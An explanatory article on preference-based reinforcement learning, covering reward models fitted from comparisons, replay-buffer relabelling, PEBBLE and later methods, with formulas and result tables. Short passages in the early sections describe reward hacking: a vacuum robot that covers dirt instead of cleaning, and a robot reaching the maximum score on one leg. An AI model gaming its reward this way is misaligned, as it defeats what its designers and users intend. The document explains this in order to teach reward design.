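# Preference-based reinforcement learning with reused experience and imperfect teachers

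## Learning a task from comparisons instead of a programmed reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour instead of a programmed reward. An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as the controller of a simulated robot. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward, a formula that gives the agent a number after every action, and the agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total. In the preference-based version, a teacher compares two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many of these choices to score the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. The teacher can be a person, a script or another AI model.

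### A robot that learns to walk

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk to the right using comparisons from paid contractors who knew nothing about the learning algorithm. For each comparison, a contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and judged them first on whether the robot's centre, the joint where its three limbs meet, moved to the right. If the clips were roughly tied on that, the contractor chose the one with the higher centre. The average answer took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons took less than an hour in total.

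The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step the agent receives a *state*, which for this robot is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses an *action*, the forces to apply at its joints. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing this rule. A *segment* is a short run of consecutive states and actions, which a person sees as a clip. In the robot tasks of 2017, a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. A *query* asks the teacher to compare two segments, and the teacher's answer is the *label*: first better, second better or equal. (The contractors also had a "can't tell" button, and the program discarded those pairs.) The *feedback budget* is the total number of queries a training run allows.

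The agent does not chase the reward of the next step alone. A policy that hurls the robot forward earns a good deal for half a second and nothing once the robot lies on the ground. What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast a reward's weight falls with delay. With γ = 0.99, the value Christiano and colleagues used for video games, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the field's standard symbols, which also appear below: s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy.

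### Why programmed rewards are hard to write

A programmer could write a reward for walking directly, say as forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, but the result can still disappoint. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated robot on its benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human teacher, the same robot learned to walk on both legs. The evidence is a strip of video frames, and the researchers were the teachers, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

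In reward hacking, or reward exploitation, an agent collects the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when all the dirt is gone. The robot sees dirt only through a camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead. The survey lists three other difficulties with designing rewards. A reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and the right balance is hard to find. Some events call for an infinite penalty, which the standard algorithms can't handle. A task with several aims requires a trade-off between them, and often nobody knows what it should be.

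In medicine, programming a reward can mean assigning an arbitrary number to a patient's death. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work on cancer treatment that set this number at −60, and the resulting treatment policy may depend on that choice. Physical robots also need sensors to measure the reward. Engineers have used accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still treats reward hacking as a recurring failure of reward design, along with redundant reward terms and rewards that do not match people's preferences.

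A teacher could instead demonstrate the task, but few people can control a many-jointed body unlike their own. An agent that only imitates also cannot perform much better than the person it copies. Comparing two clips is easier for the teacher, who only needs to recognise which behaviour is better.

### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked the teacher to compare clips rather than score each one because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They report this from experience, without measurements. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores when both are free of human error. A program supplied either the better clip of each pair or each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size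 that the exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari video games, where the experiment reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

Each comparison carries little information. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a label is often a single bit, applies only to the two pieces of behaviour compared, and doesn't show which actions led to the preference. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. An agent may need millions of time steps to learn a task, but the reward model can score all of them after the teacher has judged a tiny share. In the 2017 experiments, the teacher judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

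### Fresh experience and stored experience

Whether the reward is programmed or learned, the agent needs an algorithm to improve its policy. Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called the *critic* or Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated returns.

The critic learns from single *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Its estimate for the current step should equal the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and training adjusts the network to reduce any difference. The transitions can come from the current policy or a much earlier one.

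Reinforcement learning algorithms fall into two families, depending on whether they reuse past experience. An *on-policy* learner uses only fresh experience from its current policy and discards it after the update. An *off-policy* learner stores its transitions in a *replay buffer* and draws from it repeatedly, so it usually needs far fewer steps in the environment to reach the same skill.

With a programmed reward, old transitions stay valid because the formula never changes. But a reward model changes whenever the teacher answers more queries, so the replay buffer holds rewards from a mixture of older models, and the critic trains on scores that the newest model would not give. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learners because they wanted methods that tolerate a changing reward, and they accepted that these methods need a lot of fresh experience.

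### From ranked robots to reused experience

The earliest experiments were small. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrated a policy and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A program estimated the return from these rankings and used the estimate to search for the next policy to demonstrate. The motive was swarm robotics, where an expert can see that the swarm as a whole behaves better but cannot say what each small robot should do. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new demonstration by how informative its ranking would be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two modest problems, getting a car out of a valley by building up momentum and planning a simulated course of cancer treatment. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) asked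 for comparisons between short runs of two policies from the same state, but used simulated answers instead of an expert's.

Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to deep neural networks in 2017. They used short clips where Akrour and colleagues had used whole runs, and so gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. With 700 labels, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, though each result with a human teacher comes from a single run. On one task, a four-legged robot trained on human labels did better than one trained on labels that a script generated from the programmed reward. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, agents learned a good deal on most of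 the seven games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The experiments also included behaviours that had no programmed reward. For example, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of one researcher's time.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that demand long exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress because an agent acting at random shows the teacher no behavior worth preferring. Recorded games from a human player gave the agent a starting point. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Their learner was already off-policy. It stored transitions without rewards, and the current reward model computed their rewards when they were used for training.

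PEBBLE, in 2021, did not use demonstrations. It combined a period of exploration before the first query with an off-policy critic, and recomputed every stored reward whenever the reward model changed, a step called *relabelling*. Until then, most experiments had used scripted teachers that never made mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers that make mistakes, skip queries or judge a clip mostly by its end.

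Outcome School's *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* describes how the same line of work led to training language models from human feedback, the technique behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT. For language models, people compare text answers instead of clips, and the model takes the place of the robot's policy.

### The recurring test tasks

Most of the experiments on reused experience draw on two collections of simulated tasks. One of them, the DeepMind Control Suite, includes movement tasks for a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. Researchers score an agent there by its return under the *true reward*, the benchmark's own reward function, which the agent never receives. To compare results across tasks, B-Pref divides this return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons led to the same final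 performance.

Meta-world contains tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task. Meta-world also has a true reward, and a *scripted teacher* is a program that answers each query by using this reward to pick the better segment. Because the true reward gives credit for partial progress, an arm that always hovers near the button may get a respectable return but have a success rate of zero.

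The environment can leak information about the hidden reward. For example, many simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, which is itself a clue about the task. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues removed such endings and blacked out the score display in the Atari games.

Both kinds of task remain in use. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports success rates on five Meta-world tasks but takes its walking and running tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded experience from which an agent learns without acting in the simulation. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two sources. D4RL has its own normalised score, so recent locomotion figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

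### The whole loop

In the interactive setting, training alternates with questions to the teacher. Asking all the questions at the start works badly because the agent soon reaches situations that no clip has shown. When Christiano and colleagues tried asking everything at the start on Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. A typical off-policy run therefore goes as follows.

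1. The agent explores without any task reward and stores its transitions in the replay buffer.
2. Training pauses for a *feedback session*. A selection rule picks pairs of segments from the stored experience.
3. The teacher labels each pair as first better, second better or equal. Pairs that the teacher cannot compare drop out.
4. The reward model trains on all labels so far, so that the segments the teacher preferred tend to receive the higher total score.
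5. The program relabels the replay buffer with the updated reward model.
6. The agent returns to the environment. The reward model scores each new transition, and the critic and the policy train on random samples from the buffer, old and new together.
7. After a fixed number of steps the run goes back to step 2. Once the feedback budget is spent, the agent continues to train on the last reward model.
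8. The researchers measure the final policy by its true return or its success rate. For a task with no true reward, such as the backflip, they watch the agent and judge for themselves.

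## Fitting a reward model to the teacher's answers

The reward model must score every state-action pair, but the teacher only picks the better of two segments. Fitting the model therefore requires a rule that uses the scores to predict which segment the teacher will pick. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the teacher's choices.

### From scores to a predicted answer

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's score of one step, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the sums of these scores over the first and the second segment. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the second segment is

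$$P_2 = \frac{e^{S_2}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_2-S_1)}}$$

and $P_1 = 1 - P_2$. Only the difference between the two sums counts. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The sum has no discount factor, so a good moment counts the same at the start of a segment as at the end. The formula also implies that a teacher almost never errs when one segment is far better. People may still err in such cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random.

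Suppose the reward model scores the three steps of one segment at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and those of another at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The sums are 0.7 and 1.4, a difference of 0.7, so the model predicts that the teacher will prefer the second segment with probability 0.668.

### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. Write the label as a pair of target probabilities $(y_1, y_2)$: (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is better and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal. The *cross-entropy loss* for one query is

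$$L = -\,y_1 \log P_1 - y_2 \log P_2$$

and training minimises its average over all labels so far. If the teacher in the example prefers the second segment, the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403. If the teacher prefers the first, it is −log 0.332 = 1.103.

The gradient gives the direction in which each score should move. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score of any single step gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)} = P_2 - y_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)} = P_1 - y_1$$

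where the superscript marks the segment. Neither expression depends on the step $t$, so every step in a segment receives the same push. Training moves against the gradient. If the teacher agrees with the prediction, all three scores in the second segment get an upward push of 0.332 and all three in the first get an equal downward push. If the teacher disagrees, the pushes reverse and double to 0.668, because the model has more to correct.

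If the teacher agrees and each score moves by a tenth of its push, the second segment's scores rise to 0.533, 0.633 and 0.333, the first segment's fall to 0.167, 0.067 and 0.367, and the predicted probability rises from 0.668 to 0.711. The differences between steps within a segment stay the same, because one label contains no information about which of the three steps led to the preference.

The reward model learns how to score each part of a segment from comparisons of many segments. For example, if the teacher prefers a clip in which a robot takes a clean stride and then stumbles to one in which it lies on the ground, the scores of both the stride and the stumble go up. If a clip with a similar stumble later loses to one with two clean strides, the stumble's score goes down. Over many comparisons, these changes add up to a lower score for the stumble than for the stride.

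One neural network produces all the scores, so a change that raises one step's score also tends to raise the scores of similar states and actions. This lets a few hundred labels cover a great deal of behaviour, but it also spreads mistakes to similar steps.

### What comparisons cannot determine

If both segments have $H$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every score raises both sums by $Hc$ and leaves their difference unchanged. Every predicted probability and every loss therefore stays the same, so labels on segments of equal length cannot determine whether an ordinary step is worth +0.2 or −0.3.

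In many tasks, adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm. If episodes never end, or always last the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, if episodes never end and the discount factor is 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to every policy's return.

The constant matters when the agent's behaviour can end an episode early. Suppose that a walking robot earns 0.2 per step, that an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and that a fall ends it. Ignoring discounting, a robot that keeps walking collects 20 and one that falls after 10 steps collects 2. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes these totals to −30 and −3. Both reward models fit the teacher's labels equally well, but under the second the best policy is to fall quickly. In tasks where success ends the episode, a high constant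 can cause the opposite error, because the agent can earn more by delaying success.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero, by convention, because the comparisons don't determine what constant to add to them. They also replaced early episode endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. The choice of constant is harmless when episodes have a fixed length. The standard benchmarks also use fixed lengths, with 500 steps per episode in Meta-World and 1,000 in the DeepMind Control Suite, so good results there aren't evidence that a method can handle early endings.

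Comparing segments of different lengths would give some information about the constant, since a longer segment includes it more times. Lee and colleagues did not do this in B-Pref. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that such comparisons are necessary when the true reward is a fixed penalty per step, as in a race to a goal, because any two segments of equal length then tie.

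Doubling every score makes the reward model's predictions more confident. If the teacher sometimes prefers the worse segment, those mistakes limit how confident the model should be, which determines the scale of the scores. With a scripted teacher that never errs, scaling up the scores always reduces the loss further once the model predicts every answer correctly, so something other than the teacher's answers has to stop the scores from growing.

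### The usual choices

The reward model in PEBBLE is a small network with three layers of 256 units each. For stability, Lee and colleagues trained three such networks and passed each output through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. B-Pref kept this design.

Averaging the scores of several networks, called an *ensemble*, helps because a few hundred labels leave much of the reward function undetermined. Networks that start from different random weights can fit the same labels but give different scores to behaviour that no teacher has judged, and averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the labels and held out about 37% of the labels to check for overfitting. They normalised each network's scores before averaging because each network has its own arbitrary level and scale. Disagreement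 within the ensemble can also guide the choice of queries. They tested a single network too, but also chose its queries at random, so the test does not isolate the benefit of averaging.

The tanh bound keeps the scores from growing without limit, but it also gives the learned reward a different scale from the true one. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues plotted the two rewards over trained agents' runs and found them "reasonably well-aligned" apart from the scale. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found that the output function could change learning significantly. They tried tanh and an unbounded alternative with every method they compared, and the unbounded version performed better for PEBBLE.

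Segments typically last between 10 and 50 steps. PEBBLE used 50 for locomotion and 10 for the robot arm, and B-Pref used 50 and 25. For human teachers, the choice depends partly on how long clips take to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and single frames would have required far more comparisons.

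On the four-legged walking task, with ten runs per setting, Lee and colleagues found that longer segments led to better performance than feedback on single steps. They suggest that longer segments provide more context. But their teacher was a script that adds up exact rewards and needs no context, and the reward model scores each step on its own. A more likely explanation is that one label on two 50-step segments adjusts 100 scores, while a label on two single steps adjusts only two. The drawback is less precise credit for individual steps, since the scores of all 50 steps in a segment move together.

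The effect of the scores' scale also depends on segment length, and with long segments even small score differences per step can make the model's prediction nearly certain. An average difference of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 over 10 steps, which means a predicted probability of 73%. Over 50 steps it adds up to 5, which means more than 99%.

A label of "equal" uses the target (0.5, 0.5), which pulls the two sums together. In the worked example, this target would push each score in the second segment down by 0.168 and each score in the first up by the same amount. Ties are informative as long as they do not dominate. On the four-legged robot in B-Pref, agents did better with a teacher that called near-ties equal than with one that always picked the segment with the higher true reward. This may be because a forced choice between two almost identical segments gives the model the same target as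 a choice between a stride and a fall.

### Rewards that encode how the environment works

The reward model normally trains only on labelled segments. The rest of the replay buffer has no labels, but it records what happened after each action. Metcalf and colleagues used this record to help the reward model recognise actions with similar outcomes.

REED splits the reward model into two parts. The larger part converts a state and an action into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and a simple layer on top converts the representation into a reward. Before each feedback session, the larger part trains on all stored transitions to predict a representation of the next state. The whole reward model then trains on the teacher's labels as usual. Two actions that lead to similar states should end up with similar representations, so a label about one also helps the model score the other.

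Metcalf and colleagues tried two training objectives for the prediction. One rewards a close match between the predicted and actual next states. The other, a *contrastive* objective, requires the network to pick the actual next state from a set of candidates. The table shows results for PEBBLE with and without the contrastive version. The teacher was an error-free script, and each score is an average over ten runs. As in B-Pref, scores are relative to an agent trained on the true reward, but here they are averaged over all of training.

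| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
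| Sweep into hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The gains are largest with the fewest labels. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), the full version of the work, reports that 50 labels with the method match 500 without it on the three locomotion tasks. The 2022 figures clearly show this for the four-legged robot. On the other two tasks, performance was somewhat worse with the method and 50 labels than without it and 500, though the difference is within the spread between runs.

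On the robot arm, the gains were smaller and the matching objective failed completely. Meta-World states are vectors that all point in nearly the same direction, so the network could match the next state by copying the current one, and learned nothing about the environment. The contrastive objective avoided this problem. When Metcalf and colleagues combined the method with an on-policy learner instead of PEBBLE, only the four-legged robot improved much.

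### Pre-training on poor behaviour

A new reward model gives random scores, so the first labels are partly used to train it to give flailing low scores. Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), does this training before the teacher answers anything.

1. A policy that acts at random produces 50,000 transitions.
2. The program labels every one of them with the lowest reward possible in the task, which is zero in the benchmarks.
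3. The reward model trains to predict these values, by minimising the squared error.
4. The same transitions go into the agent's replay buffer. The agent then acts and learns for a while, so that the first queries show the teacher something other than the random behaviour.
5. Ordinary training from comparisons begins.

Step 3 gives the reward model an absolute level for poor behaviour, which comparisons cannot provide. But the later comparisons do not constrain the scores to stay at that level.

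Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and three methods derived from it, and tested each on nine tasks with five runs each. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. With 100 labels on two-legged walking, PEBBLE's final return rose from 174 to 490 out of a possible 1,000. On a task where a robot arm uses a hammer, PEBBLE's success rate rose from 10% to 66%. The comparison was fair in that the methods without SDP received the same random data. However, a significance test can miss real harm when there are only five runs. On locking a door, the success rate of one of the four methods fell from 62% to 40%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

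Sixteen people also served as teachers on two simple balancing tasks, with 40 and 48 queries. SDP did better than plain PEBBLE on both.

The method relies on the data being poor. When Muslimani and Taylor used transitions from a fully trained agent instead, SDP failed because it trained the reward model to give good behaviour zero reward. SDP can still help when some of the data is good. The random policy on the four-legged robot reached true rewards of almost 1 on some steps, yet SDP raised PEBBLE's return there from 350 to 753. The data also has to come from the environment. SDP worked much worse with random numbers in place of real states and actions, so its benefit does not come only from starting the scores near zero.

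### Learning a correction to a prior reward

A programmer can often write down part of a reward, such as "move the hand towards the object", even when the full reward is too hard to write. One way to use that part is to train a reward model on it first and then on comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) found in *Residual Reward Models* that this can work badly. On the button task, a reward model trained first on demonstrations got stuck at 20% success when its training switched to comparisons.

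They kept the prior reward fixed instead and trained a second term to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior reward and $r'$, the *residual*, is a neural network that also receives the prior's value as an input. Their sum goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and only the residual learns from the labels. With this structure, the same prior from demonstrations led to 100% success.

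The formula follows from assuming that the true reward probably lies near the prior, $r^0$. The most probable reward given the labels then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the square of the residual. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a tanh bound, so the residual can add or subtract at most 1 per step. The prior and the residual therefore need similar scales, because a residual learned from comparisons could not correct a much larger prior and would outweigh a much smaller one.

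The prior can come from a programmer, from demonstrations or from a language model. For two-legged walking, GPT-5 wrote a reward from the environment's code, without seeing the benchmark's own reward. It picked the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and height) but added them, whereas the benchmark multiplies them. A robot that stands still could therefore collect half of the maximum reward. The comparisons then have to correct this kind of mistake.

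All three kinds of prior improved on PEBBLE across the tests. With a tenth of the usual labels on the robot arm, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a programmed or language-model prior stayed at 85% or more. Agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. Even a prior with its sign reversed led to full success on a test task, because the residual can learn that a low prior value goes with good behaviour.

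The test tasks favour the method because the programmed priors for the robot arm measure the distances from hand to object and from object to goal, and the benchmark computes its true rewards from much the same distances. In the test with human teachers, five volunteers answered 400 queries about opening a window, and the agent with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a guide, so the labels may reflect that number as much as the volunteers' judgement.

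Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a physical robot arm, using scripted labels during training. After 800,000 training steps, the policy trained with a prior that measured only the distance from hand to object picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts. The PEBBLE policy never succeeded. On the easier task of pushing the block, the policy with the prior succeeded in 95% of attempts and the PEBBLE policy in 90%.

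## Training the policy on old experience while the reward keeps changing

Once a reward model can score every step, an ordinary off-policy algorithm can train the agent on those scores. Most work since 2021 uses soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC assumes that the reward for a given state and action stays fixed, but a learned reward changes after every feedback session.

### How soft actor-critic learns

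SAC gives the agent a bonus for the *entropy* of its policy, the average of −log π(a|s), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The temperature α sets the weight of this bonus relative to the reward. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives instead of settling early on one behavior.

The critic $Q_\theta(s,a)$, a neural network with weights θ, includes future bonuses in its estimate of the return. For each transition that it draws from the buffer, SAC computes a target from the reward and the next state $s'$:

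$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\left[\,Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

Training then adjusts θ to reduce the average of $(Q_\theta(s,a)-y)^2$. The next action $a'$ is a new sample from the current policy, not the action the agent took at the time. $Q_{\bar\theta}$ is the *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the critic that keeps the targets from changing sharply with every update. Many implementations train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to overestimate values.

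The policy update takes states from the buffer and changes the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\left[\,Q_\theta(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\,\right]$$

If the agent had only two actions, with estimated values of 5 and 4, the best policy under this formula would choose the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and almost always at α = 0.1. The scale of the learned reward therefore matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving α. Error-free labels don't determine that scale. Implementations that adjust α automatically during training are less sensitive to it.

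Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain why the critic can learn from transitions that any policy produced. The target covers only one step, and the current policy affects it only through $a'$, the action at the next state. The environment determines what happens between $s$ and $s'$. If a robot in a certain posture pushes off with its left leg, the physics is the same whether the policy that chose the push is a minute or a day old.

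A target that sums several rewards before adding the critic's estimate can be biased, because those rewards depend on the old policy's later actions. If an old policy took a good stride and then fell over, a three-step target would count the fall against the stride, even if the current policy would have stayed upright. This bias may be tolerable in practice. In a comparison of about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, Kleuker and colleagues found that multi-step targets from replayed experience improved SAC even without a correction, most clearly on tasks with continuous actions. However, their rewards were fixed. With a learned reward, a longer target would also add up more of the reward model's errors.

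### How old rewards mislead the critic

Only the reward in an old transition goes out of date. Suppose the value of the next state, including the entropy bonus, is 5 and the discount factor is 0.99. The buffer holds a reward of 0.3 from the reward model in use when the agent recorded the transition, so the target is 0.3 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.25. If the newest reward model scores the same step at −0.2, the target should be 4.75.

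An error of 0.5 is small for one step, but the critic learns each value from the next one, so errors accumulate along the way. If every step carries the same error, the estimated return can be wrong by

$$0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.99^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

With scores between −1 and 1, as in PEBBLE, returns without the entropy bonus can range from −100 to 100, so this error is a quarter of that range.

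The buffer mixes rewards from different models, which can change how the critic ranks actions, whereas an error that is the same everywhere would not. Suppose the buffer holds a hundred nearly identical transitions in which the robot lunges forward, eighty with the old reward of 0.3 and twenty with the new reward of −0.2. The critic minimises a squared error, so it learns the average, 0.2. Another action leads to an equally valuable state and has a reward of 0.1 under the newest model. The critic ranks the lunge above this action, although the newest model gives the lunge a much lower reward.

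Even two equally good reward models can cause this problem. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the scores, so a new model may score every step 0.2 lower than the old one and fit the labels just as well. This is harmless if all the rewards come from the new model, but if the buffer contains rewards from both, early behaviour looks better than recent behaviour, and the critic steers the agent back towards it.

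Scores can change more between sessions when there are fewer labels. Metcalf and colleagues measured how much the predicted reward of each stored transition varied from one reward model to the next, on two-legged and four-legged walking tasks with ten runs each. When labels were scarce, a reward model that had also learned how the environment works gave more stable scores than an ordinary one, but the difference was small with more labels. They attribute their method's better policies partly to this stability. However, stability alone is weak evidence of quality, because a reward model that learned nothing would also give perfectly stable scores.

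Relabelling stored transitions with the current reward model removes the mixture of old and new rewards. The reward model needs only the state and action, which are both in the buffer. Ibarz and colleagues computed each reward when the learner sampled the transition, whereas PEBBLE relabels the whole buffer after each reward model update.

### PEBBLE step by step

In PEBBLE, Lee, Smith and Abbeel first train the agent to reach as many different states as possible, without any task reward. They do this because a new agent moves at random, and a teacher can't convey much by comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. The agent maximises the entropy of the visited states, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around a state $s$.

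Nobody knows this density, but the distance to nearby states gives an estimate. Let $d$ be the distance from a state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $N$ stored states. About $k$ of the $N$ states then lie in a ball of radius $d$, whose volume grows as $d^m$ if a state consists of $m$ numbers. The density is therefore roughly proportional to $k/(N d^m)$, and −log $p(s)$ equals $m \log d$ plus a constant. Dropping the constant and the factor $m$ leaves the exploration reward:

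$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \left\lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \right\rVert$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$. A state at distance 2 from this neighbour earns 0.69, and one at distance 0.5 earns −0.69. SAC trains on this reward as on any other, so the agent moves towards states unlike those it has already visited. The reward doesn't depend on whether a state is useful, so a new way of falling over earns as much as an equally new way of standing up.

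The exploration phase lasts 10,000 steps and produces a policy capable of varied behaviour, along with a buffer of examples of it. The critic is less useful because it has learned to predict the exploration reward. PEBBLE's published code then resets the critic and trains it on the learned reward.

The first feedback session follows, and the run then alternates between feedback sessions, each ending with relabelling, and a fixed number of training steps.

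A budget of 1,400 queries lasts for ten sessions of 140 queries each. If the first session takes place at step 10,000, at the end of exploration, and the rest follow every 20,000 steps, the tenth takes place at step 190,000. The reward model then stays fixed for the remaining 81% of a million-step run. Old rewards stop being a problem, but the teacher can no longer correct the reward model if the agent discovers behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

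Relabelling takes little compute on this schedule. The buffer holds 10,000 transitions at the first session and 190,000 at the tenth, so the reward model rescores a million transitions in total. Scoring each transition whenever the learner draws it would require 180 million scores between the first and last sessions alone, since the learner makes one update per step, on a batch of 1,000 transitions, for 180,000 steps.

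Recomputing the rewards takes more computation as the buffer grows, and more when the reward model processes images instead of short lists of numbers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), in which an AI model judges images of a simulated robot, limits the buffer's size partly to keep this computation from growing without bound. It also keeps an entropy-driven exploration phase, on the grounds that its experiments run in simulation. Seeking out unfamiliar states for thousands of steps would take time on a physical robot and might damage it.

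### How well PEBBLE works

Lee, Smith and Abbeel compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 method, which uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm than the ones Christiano and colleagues used. They tested both on cheetah running and on two-legged and four-legged walking, with an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs per setting. The teacher answered up to 1,400 queries for PEBBLE and up to 2,100 for Preference PPO.

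They also trained SAC and PPO on the true reward. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC did with the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO with the true reward, even with more queries. Each method needs to be compared with its own learner, because SAC learns these tasks in far fewer steps than PPO whatever the source of the reward. On six robot-arm tasks, which required thousands of labels, PEBBLE again matched SAC and did better than Preference PPO.

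This comparison can't show that PEBBLE did better because it reused experience, since it also had an exploration phase and a different rule for selecting queries. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same exploration phase and selection rule, and tuned each separately for every task. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, by a large margin on the robot arm. This is better evidence for off-policy learning with relabelling, because the two methods differed mainly in how they trained the policy. Both often did poorly with teachers that make mistakes.

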